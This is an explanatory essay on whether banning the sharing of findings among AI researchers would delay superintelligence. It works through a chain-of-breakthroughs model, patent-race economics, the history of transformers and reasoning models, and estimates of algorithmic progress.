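# Would Restricting Communication Among AI Researchers Slow AI Progress?

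## What is the argument for restricting communication?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the search for methods that let computers do what otherwise takes human thought, such as writing programs, proving theorems or holding a conversation. Some people in and around the field fear that the search will end in superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than humans at all or nearly all intellectual tasks, and that humans would lose control of it. They look for ways to slow the research down. Many of their proposals concern the specialised computers on which AI runs. Another would limit what AI researchers may tell each other, and the case for it goes like this:

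1. Superintelligence needs research findings that nobody has made yet.
2. Each of those findings builds on earlier ones, so a group that does not know the last step cannot take the next.
3. Few groups, if any, could make all of the findings alone.
4. Therefore penalties for passing findings from one researcher to another would delay superintelligence.

A *breakthrough* here is a finding that later findings need and that others could not easily do without. In the *chain model*, research is a series of breakthroughs that researchers must make in order, because each requires knowledge of the one before.

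### Who makes the argument

A commenter made roughly this argument in July 2026 on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The comment was prompted by the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while requiring AI research to stay open to the public. The blog Planned Obsolescence welcomed that rule in *Total research transparency would be nice*. The commenter objected to it, arguing that the plan lacked "the most potent brake" on better algorithms, which was to penalize researchers who pass new knowledge to one another.

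The commenter argues from history. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on it. As far as the commenter could tell, earlier breakthroughs in machine learning were also made public soon after their discovery. The commenter admits to knowing little about the history of AI and relies on a broader pattern, claiming that most progress in every field over the last 200 years came from people who gave their insights away. Even if that pattern holds, it shows only that progress and free sharing went together. The commenter doesn't estimate how much slower the same scientists would have been without sharing.

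Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also want publication restricted. They explain why in *Why a research ban?*, on the website for their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They worry that better algorithms may one day let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware. Controls on computers would then have to become onerous and would fail sooner. They do not know how many breakthroughs away today's systems are from AI that can do AI research and build its own smarter successors: "It could be one breakthrough. It could be five." They guess that a law against publishing clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations, and that the few who carried on would have far less funding than academic researchers get today.

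The argument is much stronger if five breakthroughs remain than if only one does. Five successive breakthroughs have four handovers between them, and a ban can slow each one. If only one breakthrough remains and everything before it is already public, there is no handover to slow, because the group that makes it needs no new information from others. A ban could still keep the finished result from spreading, which may be very valuable, but it would not delay the breakthrough itself as the chain model predicts.

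### How an AI system gets better

A modern AI system is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A computer sets the parameters through training, and no one writes them by hand. The computer feeds the system enormous amounts of text and repeatedly has it predict the next word, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error.

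Developers can get a better system out of this process by using more compute, more or cleaner data, or better algorithms. Compute is the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. The chips that supply it are expensive. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the price of one H100, a chip built for AI, at $40,000. Algorithms here include the design of the system, the rule for adjusting its parameters and the rest of the training recipe.

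Algorithmic progress means getting the same ability from less compute, or more ability from the same compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for some level of ability, a company that adopts it gains as much at that level as it would from doubling its chips. Chips have to be manufactured and shipped, but a method may fit in a few pages of text, which is why supporters of a ban care so much about what researchers write and say. A ban on communication would affect algorithms but have little effect on how many chips a company owns.

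A breakthrough could also happen outside the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom the LessWrong commenter quotes, expects the decisive ideas to come from people who experiment on very small models and post the results online. He thinks that once somebody has developed the new approach, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. If Byrnes is right, a rule that covered only the frontier labs would miss the people who matter most.

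AI findings spread by several routes. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) noted that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted papers on public servers. They sometimes included the source code, which makes it easier for outsiders to repeat the work and build on it. Staff and interns also carried ideas with them when they changed employers. Bostrom treats openness as a matter of degree, and imagines a lab whose cameras and microphones are always on so that outsiders can follow its research conversations live. A ban has to account for this range. If it stops only papers, engineers can still take findings with them when they join a rival lab.

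### Publication, compute, money and people

Restricting communication is one of many ways to slow AI progress. Katja Grace (2022) gives a long list in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, and most of them work by limiting one of four things.

Limits on publication cover papers and code, and stricter versions cover any findings that researchers share with each other. Grace lists a softer option in which a journal checks a result and announces that it exists, but keeps the details secret and records who found it so they can claim credit later. She says the physicist Leó Szilárd and his colleagues arranged something similar for nuclear research in the 1940s.

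Limits on compute restrict the making, sale or use of AI chips. These chips differ enough from the ones in phones and laptops that governments can restrict them separately. Developers can't easily get around the limits by connecting hundreds of small chips, because delays and memory problems waste much of the chips' computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario would rely mainly on compute limits and let work on algorithms continue. The participant thinks that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

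Limits on money would cut the investment and grants that pay for everything else. Limits on people would reduce the number of researchers, by persuasion or by law. The commenter who called for penalties on sharing would also welcome both kinds of limits, with no new labs, no investment in AI research, no training of new researchers, and the existing labs dissolved. The commenter would settle for penalties on sharing until such a ban becomes possible.

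Having fewer chips, less money or fewer colleagues slows a research group's own work, whatever it hears from outside. A limit on publication leaves the group's staff and machines as they were but deprives it of what it would have learned from others. It therefore slows research most where groups depend heavily on each other's results, and has little effect on a group that could have managed alone.

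### Where the argument may fail

AI progress may consist of many small gains, most of which a research group can skip or replace. If so, it doesn't depend on a sequence of discoveries that restricting communication could interrupt.

Ideas may leak, or several groups may find the same thing independently. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *AI’s Scientific Ethos and the Moat That Wouldn’t Hold*, argues that the norms of AI research undermine any single firm's attempt to hoard knowledge, and takes the transformer as its clearest example. (Google published the transformer of its own free will, though, so the example is better evidence about custom than about what researchers would do under threat of prosecution.)

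Compute may matter more than ideas. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion said that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gave no source. Scale-dependent improvements help more as compute increases, so a group that learns of one but owns few chips gains little.

One of *AI 2040*'s authors replied to the commenter that limiting what researchers can say would probably make the public worse at judging how dangerous AI is.

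Grace objects that people debating AI often treat any measure that wouldn't stop progress completely as worthless, when most things are a matter of degree. A ban that doesn't prevent all communication may still delay progress. The dispute is over how long the delay would be and whether it would justify the ban's drawbacks.

### Does openness speed AI up?

By 2017, Bostrom had asked whether more openness makes AI develop faster. Openness here means releasing all source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. For existing work, his answer is a fairly clear yes. One lab's use of an algorithm does not stop another lab from using it, so sharing it lets more people use it at almost no cost. He expected the effect to be small because so much was already public.

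The effect of openness on future research is harder to judge, because openness changes what companies gain by doing that research. If a law or a new professional norm pushed every developer to publish, rivals could copy a firm's ideas, so the firm would earn less from them and might spend less on looking for new ones. Bostrom traces this worry to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, but he also gives several reasons why firms would keep investing. Copying takes time and effort, so the originator keeps a lead for a while. Doing original research keeps a firm's staff skilled enough to follow the state of the art. A firm may own something that the new idea makes more valuable, as a mining company profits from a better way of extracting ore even when other mines copy it. The most capable young researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publications make their reputations. Openness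 also spares researchers from repeating each other's work. Bostrom called the overall effect of imposed openness ambiguous.

Bostrom was more confident about the effects of a lab opening up voluntarily. He found it plausible that this speeds progress, especially in theoretical work and in methods of production. The lab's rivals can still profit from their own secrets, so there is much less threat to their research budgets, while the benefits of sharing remain. But he cautioned that economists can build models in which a generous giveaway crowds out so much commercial research that growth slows.

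These results don't prove that a ban on sharing would slow AI, because Schumpeter's worry suggests that a ban could also encourage research. A company that may not publish can still sell what it builds, and if rivals have a harder time learning its methods, its research may become more profitable, which is a reason to do more of it. But a ban would also make groups repeat each other's work and take away young researchers' chance to build a reputation. Bostrom's reasoning gives no way to add these effects up, but it does suggest that a ban on communication that left investment alone would slow AI less than its supporters hope.

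Bostrom expected marginal increases in openness to have at most a modest influence on the speed of AI development. Criminal penalties for talking to colleagues at other labs would be more than a marginal change. They are closer to an extreme case in the same paper, in which development is perfectly closed and every developer has to make all the relevant discoveries and build all the components in-house. Unless the successful design turns out to be extremely simple, this strongly favours large groups, because a group of twice the size has more than twice the chance of getting there first. In an open field, where the winner adds one last insight to a shared stock of ideas, the chance grows only roughly in proportion to size.

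Premise 3 describes this closed world, where superintelligence arrives only when a single group has made every remaining breakthrough itself. In an open field, superintelligence can arrive sooner because each breakthrough can come from whichever group is fastest at that step. How much sooner depends on how many breakthroughs remain, how many groups are looking for them, and how strong those groups are.

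## How much longer does a chain take if nobody shares?

The chain model assumes that N breakthroughs are still missing and that M research groups of equal strength are looking for them. Let r be the *discovery rate*, the average number of breakthroughs a group finds per year when it knows all the earlier ones. At r = 0.1, a group needs ten years per breakthrough on average, but the actual wait depends on luck. The model also assumes that past effort doesn't count, so a group that has searched for eight years without success is as likely to succeed next month as a group that started yesterday.

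In *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016) studied this model as a treasure hunt in which solving each clue unlocks the next. They looked for rewards that would make researchers share each step as soon as they solved it. The effect of a ban on communication can be measured by the *slowdown factor*, which is the expected time to finish the chain under a restriction divided by the expected time with full and immediate sharing.

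This example uses N = 5, M = 10 and r = 0.1. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows how many breakthroughs remain or how fast groups find them. The results therefore illustrate how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

### Five breakthroughs and ten groups

With instant sharing, all ten groups always work on the same step. Their discovery rates add up to Mr = 1 breakthrough per year, so the expected time to finish the chain is N/(Mr) = 5 years.

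Without sharing, every group has to make all five breakthroughs itself. That would take one group N/r = 50 years on average. But the chain ends when the luckiest of the ten groups finishes, which happens much sooner. To calculate when, begin with the chance that a single group is still at work after t years because it has made fewer than N breakthroughs:

e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(N−1)/(N−1)!]

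Raising this to the power M gives the chance that none of the M groups has finished. After 20 years, for example, any one group has a 95 percent chance of still working, but the chance that all ten are still working is only 58 percent. The expected time until the first group finishes is the area under this curve from t = 0 onwards. That area is 21.9 years, so the slowdown factor is about 4.4.

The same calculation for chains of other lengths, still with ten groups and r = 0.1, gives:

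| Breakthroughs remaining | Years with instant sharing | Years without sharing | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9.7 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 21.9 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 57 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 852 | 8.5 |

If only one breakthrough remains, there are no intermediate results to share, so secrecy causes no delay. As the chain gets longer, the factor by which secrecy lengthens the project rises towards M, the number of groups, here 10. This is because good and bad luck even out over many steps, so the fastest group finishes only slightly ahead of the average, and ten groups that don't share are little faster than one. Banerjee and colleagues prove a more general result. If the number of steps grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of groups, withholding results lengthens the project by a factor proportional to the number of groups.

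### Large groups and short lags

Research groups are unlikely to be equal. Suppose the largest group has a share s of the field's total discovery rate. Working alone, it would take 1/s times as long as the whole field working together. The other groups can shorten that time but not lengthen it, so the slowdown factor is at most 1/s.

If the largest group has a quarter of the total, the factor is at most 4, and the five-year chain takes at most 20 years. The actual figure is a little lower because a smaller group may get lucky. If nine groups split the other three quarters equally, the chain takes about 18 years, a factor of 3.5. A merger between two big labs would lower the maximum, as long as researchers within a company could still talk to each other.

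The other limit comes from the *sharing lag*, the time between one group's finding and the moment other groups know it, by publication, leak or rediscovery. Suppose that every finding reaches everyone after a lag L. In the worst case, all the groups stand idle until the news of each step has arrived, and only then start on the next. The chain then consists of N searches with N − 1 waits between them, so the expected time is at most

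N/(Mr) + (N − 1)L

In practice the group that made the finding carries on during the wait, so the real figure is lower.

With a lag of four months, the chain takes at most 6.3 years instead of five, a slowdown factor of at most 1.27. The lag would have to exceed four years for this bound to reach the 22 years that the chain takes under total silence. A ban that only delays the spread of findings by a few months therefore accomplishes little in this example, so its supporters need to know how long AI findings stay secret in practice.

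The effect of a lag depends on how long it is relative to the wait between breakthroughs. When the ten groups together make one breakthrough a year, four months is a third of the average wait. If every group worked ten times as fast, the chain would take half a year with open sharing, but could take up to 1.8 years with the same four-month lag and would take 2.2 years with no sharing. A given amount of leakage therefore undermines a ban less when discoveries come quickly.

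### Uneven steps, luck and detours

The steps in the example are equally hard, which makes secrecy look more effective than it may be. If one of the five breakthroughs took an open field four years and the other four took three months each, the total would still be five years. Without sharing, though, the chain would take about 12 years, and the slowdown factor would drop from 4.4 to 2.5. A chain with one very hard step behaves much like a chain with only one step. Anyone who thinks that one great insight and some routine work separate today's AI from superintelligence should therefore expect little delay from a ban.

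The gain from sharing also depends on luck. If every group needed exactly ten years for every step, all ten would complete each step on the same day, and none would have anything to tell the others. Sharing finished results helps because different groups get lucky at different steps. (Groups that also shared their failures and half-finished work would gain even in the clockwork case, but the chain model leaves that kind of sharing out.)

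Ten groups may also be less than ten times as fast as one, since adding researchers to a problem often brings diminishing returns. In *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, Bessen and Maskin (2009) express this with two probabilities. If one firm makes an invention with probability p₁, two firms trying for it succeed with a probability p₂ between p₁ and 2p₁. The value of p₂ is near 2p₁ when the firms follow different lines of research and near p₁ when they try the same things. If ten open groups overlap so much that they move only five times as fast as one, the shared chain takes ten years. A silent field still needs no more than the 50 years that a single group would take, so the slowdown factor is at most 5, compared with at most 10 when rates are additive.

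Not every route has to pass through the same breakthroughs, either. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms racing to develop a product such as a vaccine. Each firm can use existing technology or look for a new technology that would speed up the rest of the work. The new route is quicker on average, even counting the time spent finding the technology. But a firm that never finds it or hears of it from its rival can still finish by the old route, whereas in a strict chain it would be stuck. The new technology may therefore not count as a breakthrough at all, and the time needed for the old route limits how much delay secrecy can cause.

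### Many small gains

Perhaps AI improves through many small gains that researchers can make in any order, rather than through a chain. If superintelligence requires combining every gain on some list in one system, a silent group still has to find the whole list by itself, just as it had to complete the whole chain. The formulas and the slowdown factors therefore stay the same, as long as any group can work on any gain that is still missing.

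Groups that don't share their findings duplicate each other's work. If ten such groups each find 20 of 100 possible gains at random, they make 200 findings in total, but only about 89 are different gains and the other 111 are repeats. Each group can use only its own 20. If they had shared, they could have found all 100 in half the time at the same pace of work. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, a theoretical study of races in which firms hide their progress, such duplication occurs mainly in the early stages.

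Secrecy slows progress less when groups can do without a particular gain. A group that lacks one method may reach the same ability with two others, or by buying more chips. Suppose, again with an invented number, that half of the progress in AI comes from growing compute and half from algorithms, and that without sharing, each of ten groups makes only a tenth of the algorithmic progress. Progress then continues at 55 percent of its former pace, a slowdown factor of about 1.8. The factor stays below 2 however many groups there are, because growth in compute alone maintains half the former pace.

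When tasks are independent, researchers who share openly may still divide the work badly. Banerjee and colleagues describe a project in which each researcher has a speciality, and the rewards lead everyone to share results immediately but also to crowd onto the same task. With ten tasks and ten researchers, each nine times as fast at their own speciality as at anything else, they need 5 units of time on average. If each researcher did the task they were best at, the project would take about 2.9. The problem lies in the rewards, so an open field could in principle divide the work better. But an actual open field may take longer than the ideal one used for comparison in a slowdown factor.

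### Would the groups share anyway?

The slowdown factor compares a ban with full and immediate sharing, but self-interested groups may never share that way. Banerjee and colleagues analyze a case with two equally able researchers and two steps, where the first step takes half as long as the second. The first researcher to make a solution public gets the reward for it. If the reward for the second step is more than four times the reward for the first, both researchers do best to keep the first solution to themselves until they have the second. If only the final step is rewarded, withholding is always the better choice.

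Kim and Poggi reach a similar result for firms that can patent their discoveries and license them to their rival. When the prize for winning is moderate, firms disclose the new technology and both use it. Firms conceal their discoveries, and innovation slows, when the prize is very large and the law lets a firm that developed a technology in secret keep using it after a rival patents it.

The reward for building superintelligence would be enormous, so researchers may already keep findings secret, and some of the delay that a ban would cause may already exist. If findings now take a year to spread, the five-step chain takes up to 9 years without any ban. Total silence would still lengthen it to 22 years, which is 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as it takes now, depending on how much the one-year lag slows the chain.

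### Learning from a rival's product

Researchers can learn from a rival without hearing from its staff. Bessen and Maskin give the example of Lotus, whose spreadsheet program included graphics. The program's success showed that customers wanted graphics. Lotus kept its source code secret, but competitors with their own spreadsheets could add the feature at little extra cost. An AI company that sells access to its system likewise shows everyone what the system can do, though not how it does it. Such clues shorten the sharing lag, and a ban on talk between researchers would not remove them.

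In their main model, each invention builds on the one before. Unlike in the chain model, the sequence can stop for good. After each invention, a firm working alone makes the next one with probability p₁, and at least one of two firms does so with probability p₂. If nobody succeeds, the sequence ends. If p₁ is one half and the firms succeed or fail independently, p₂ is three quarters. On average, a lone firm then makes one more invention before the sequence ends, and two firms together make three.

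Bessen and Maskin argue that strong patents may therefore hold back a field such as software. A patent holder can block a rival that would have made the next invention. The holder could sell the rival a licence, but it doesn't know how much the rival expects to earn and may ask too much. An inventor may even profit from being copied, because the copier raises the chance of further inventions that both can use, provided competition doesn't destroy too much of the industry's earnings. This partly answers Schumpeter's worry that openness discourages research. After US courts strengthened software patents in the 1980s and 1990s, the firms that acquired most of them spent less on research relative to sales. Bessen and Maskin cite this as evidence, but the fall could have other causes.

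Unlike a patent, which publishes an invention but restricts its use, a ban on communication would hide the invention and let anyone who rediscovered it use it. But the inventor couldn't sell the method to a rival, even at a price that suited both. Bessen and Maskin expect that if an inventor keeps all technical information secret, other firms will find it extremely difficult to improve on the invention, and the first inventor will continue alone.

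### When groups change their effort

So far r has stayed the same whatever the groups knew about each other. In economists' models of patent races, firms decide how hard to work and when to give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, considers two firms that would lose money if both kept going to the end. The firm that is behind stays in only if it has some chance of becoming the favourite. When overtaking is impossible, a tiny head start is enough to make the rival quit. When the work has two stages, the firm that is behind may overtake by finishing the first stage sooner, so it may stay in until the other firm finishes that stage.

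When groups quit, progress slows by a smaller proportion if the groups don't share than if they do. If five of the ten groups in the worked example quit at the start, the chain would take 27 years instead of 22 without sharing, and 10 years instead of 5 with sharing. This is because a group that shares nothing speeds up the field only if it is the first to finish the whole chain.

News of a success can change how hard others work even when it contains no technical detail. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs. If progress is public, a firm with no breakthrough works less hard once its rival has one, but a firm with one breakthrough works harder once its rival has one too. If progress is secret, a firm without a breakthrough becomes steadily more convinced that it is behind and reduces its effort anyway. A ban that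 stopped papers but allowed product launches would still let such news spread, and the news's effect on speed would depend on whether most groups were far behind or close to the front.

The groups may also not know whether the next step is possible. Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, study two firms in that position. Each firm discloses the first-stage solution if it finds it early. If it finds the solution later, it withholds it, hoping the rival will soon give up. If it has found nothing after long enough, it quits. Penalties for sharing would remove the early disclosures, from which the rival learns that the step is feasible and how to do it. More groups might then give up on a solvable problem. The chain model omits this possible source of delay because it assumes that somebody always finishes eventually.

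Openness can also drive people away. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) considers scientists who must leave their everyday research to join a race for a major result. The rules about sharing affect who takes part at each stage, so the paper calls it "far from trivial" whether sharing speeds up progress on the main problem.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) most directly challenges the fixed discovery rate. It models three AI labs during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its systems more capable. The first to reach the end of this period has the best chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three have at stake. In the model, the labs get through the period in 18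 months if they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that serves their joint interest.

Gan concludes that if every lab published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the 69-month pace without any rule. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no race to win. Each lab would also bear the full danger created by its own work, because its research would advance every lab's systems. Openness makes the field almost four times slower here, a slowdown similar to the one secrecy causes in the five-step chain.

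The two results are compatible because the chain model holds effort fixed, while Gan lets labs adjust it. Which effect matters more depends on how seriously labs take the danger. Gan takes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project and calls the numbers illustrative. Labs that thought their research was safe would have much less reason to slow down when rivals could read their findings. Gan also points out that real openness would fall short of the ideal, since labs release findings late and keep some of their research private.

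## Is AI progress a chain of breakthroughs?

The chain model predicts a long delay only if AI advances by steps that no research group can skip. Language models are a good test case, because their main ideas are recent and researchers published most of them.

### From attention to reasoning models

Before 2017 most language systems were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. The LSTM, the most successful kind, dates from 1997. Recurrent networks struggled with translation because they had to fit the whole sentence into the summary before producing the first word. In 2014 three academics, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, published a remedy called attention. To produce each word of the translation, their system gave every word of the original sentence a weight and drew mostly on those with the highest weights.

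In 2017, eight researchers at Google built the transformer by keeping attention and dropping the recurrent network around it. The model relates each word to the others directly, without first computing a summary of the preceding words, so chips can process a whole passage at once during training. That made much larger training runs practical. Google published both the design and the code.

LSTMs could have done some of what transformers do, though only with far more compute. Other researchers might also have found the transformer a few years later. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that nobody could have suppressed it for long. If nobody had found it by 2026, the compute now available might make even a badly built transformer 100 times better than an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times better, and researchers would be very unlikely to overlook a gain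 of that size.

The next step was pre-training, which means training a model on a large body of general text before adapting it to any particular task. OpenAI did this with a transformer in 2018 and published the result as GPT. Pre-training did not require the transformer, since Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google had pre-trained LSTMs in 2015. But the transformer let OpenAI pre-train at a much larger scale, with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI published papers on both but did not release GPT-3's parameters.

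In 2020 OpenAI also published scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its number of parameters, the amount of text it is trained on, and the compute used. Developers could now estimate how much a bigger training run would improve a model before paying for it. Researchers at Baidu had published similar regularities in 2017, and any lab with enough chips could have measured its own. But OpenAI's formulas wrongly implied that most additional compute should go to more parameters. In 2022 DeepMind published the correction, that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, along with a model called Chinchilla.

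Training on human feedback began separately. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the main model learns to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in June 2017, the same month as the transformer, and tried it on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022 and launched ChatGPT later that year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) mentions two alternatives: direct preference optimization, which doesn't use the second model, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI system does much of the judging.

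Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. To train them, developers have a model attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, then reinforce the attempts that succeed. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024. The company reported the results but kept the training details secret, and rivals soon had reasoning models too. The method needs a model that already solves some of the problems, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that the method began to work partly because pre-trained models had become good enough to succeed sometimes. A company could train a model to that level with its own data and chips.

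So AI progress has not been a single chain of breakthroughs. The longest sequence in which each step depended on the last runs from attention through the transformer and large-scale pre-training to reasoning models. Attention passed from academics to Google, and the transformer from Google to OpenAI, both through public papers. The third handover happened inside OpenAI, so a ban on sharing between companies would not have affected it. A ban from 2014 onwards would have blocked the first two. How long that would have delayed the later steps depends on how soon Google would have thought of attention itself, and OpenAI of the transformer.

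### How fast have AI methods improved?

The standard measurement comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. Their yardstick was the loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the words that actually come next. They started from a scaling law:

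L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. The other letters are constants, including E, the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became. To account for better algorithms, the researchers treated later models as if they had more parameters and training text than they really had, with both increases growing exponentially over time. They calculated the rate of progress from the increases that best fitted the data.

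Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is close to a threefold fall each year. Extrapolating this rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, but they warn that they never directly observed a gain that large. They also found that growing compute contributed more than better algorithms, accounting for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance.

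"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 7.2, with a wide interval from 3.3 to 46. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of all the gains from algorithms, or nearly two years of progress. By that estimate, a lab that missed the transformer but kept up with everything else would have been about two years behind in its methods, a modest delay for the most famous breakthrough in the field. The estimate could be too low, because the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute.

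A serious weakness of the method is that it assumes all labs have equally good algorithms at any given time. If the labs with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the method can attribute the effect of one to the other. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed this out, and the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls this point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

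### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, experiments that change one part of a system at a time and measure how much compute it needs to reach the same loss. On a small transformer, they varied features such as how the model encodes word order and the rule for adjusting its parameters. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

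The team had not tested some improvements, such as better data. Adding estimates for these from other studies raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

The team then tested whether the gains grow with compute. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers that lacked several improvements made since 2017. All were tiny by current standards, with at most 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. For each family they fitted a curve:

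L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is compute, 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a larger α means that the rest of the loss falls faster as compute grows. α was 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for retro ones and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the transformer raised α a great deal and later refinements hardly changed it. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. The advantage was about 8-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

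The Chinchilla correction also matters more at larger scale. OpenAI's recipe and DeepMind's gave similar results at the sizes OpenAI had tested and diverged beyond them. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published formulas, assuming that developers had followed OpenAI's recipe until DeepMind corrected it. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the gains are:

| Improvement | Factor by which it cuts compute | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
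|---|---|---|
| Move from LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72 percent |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16 percent |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12 percent |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100 percent |

Scale-dependent improvements therefore account for 88 percent of the gain, close to the 90 percent that a participant in the LessWrong discussion claimed without a source. The total is still short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small innovations that nobody tested might explain the gap.

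The exact numbers are very uncertain. The experiments stop several orders of magnitude below the compute of 2023, and extrapolating that far magnifies any small error in the slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of the total in every case. Better tuning might also narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers, since researchers have spent years tuning transformers and have scaled up few LSTMs.

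These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version, from November 2025, extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2025 and found a gain of 21,400 times since 2017. Forethought reports that the gain would have been only 155 times if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that nearly all of it would have come from the transformer. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the team's summary of the first version, suggests that apparent algorithmic progress may actually result from growing compute.

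If that is right, a small lab that reads about the transformer may gain a factor of 8, while a frontier lab gains a factor of hundreds. Growing compute also makes a hidden improvement easier to rediscover, because its advantage over the familiar method widens until even a crude test reveals it. The discovery rate, which the chain model holds constant, would then rise with compute. Forethought concludes that attempts to hold algorithms back will achieve less than people expect while training runs keep growing. Such attempts would be less necessary if training runs stopped growing.

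### Why later estimates are higher

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates a much faster rate for models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks how the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each level of ability on a combined index of ten benchmarks fell over time. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Estimates for individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The paper's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

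This estimate measures catch-up, which is how quickly others can match an ability that already exists. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because a lab can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation) and knows from the start that the goal is possible. MIRI's figure also includes everything after pre-training, which Ho's 2024 paper left out. In the comments on the full LessWrong post, one critic objected that some of the starting models had reached their scores by brute force, so later models could easily look efficient beside them. The author removed two of these models and still got 16-fold and 44-fold. Another problem is that developers increasingly train models to do well on the benchmarks themselves.

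*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress differently. It combines 38 benchmarks, because most are useful for only a year or two before models score near the top. It rates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale, using the values that best predict 1,324 actual scores. Its estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. An appendix gives rates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and describes them as unreliable. Ho's personal best guess, for all of training, is also about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

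Much of this "algorithmic" progress may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of seven public training recipes and seven public collections of text from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. Careful filtering probably matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text along with good. Patel and Han also think that compute savings understate what the recipes achieved, because much of the work on models went into making very large training runs possible.

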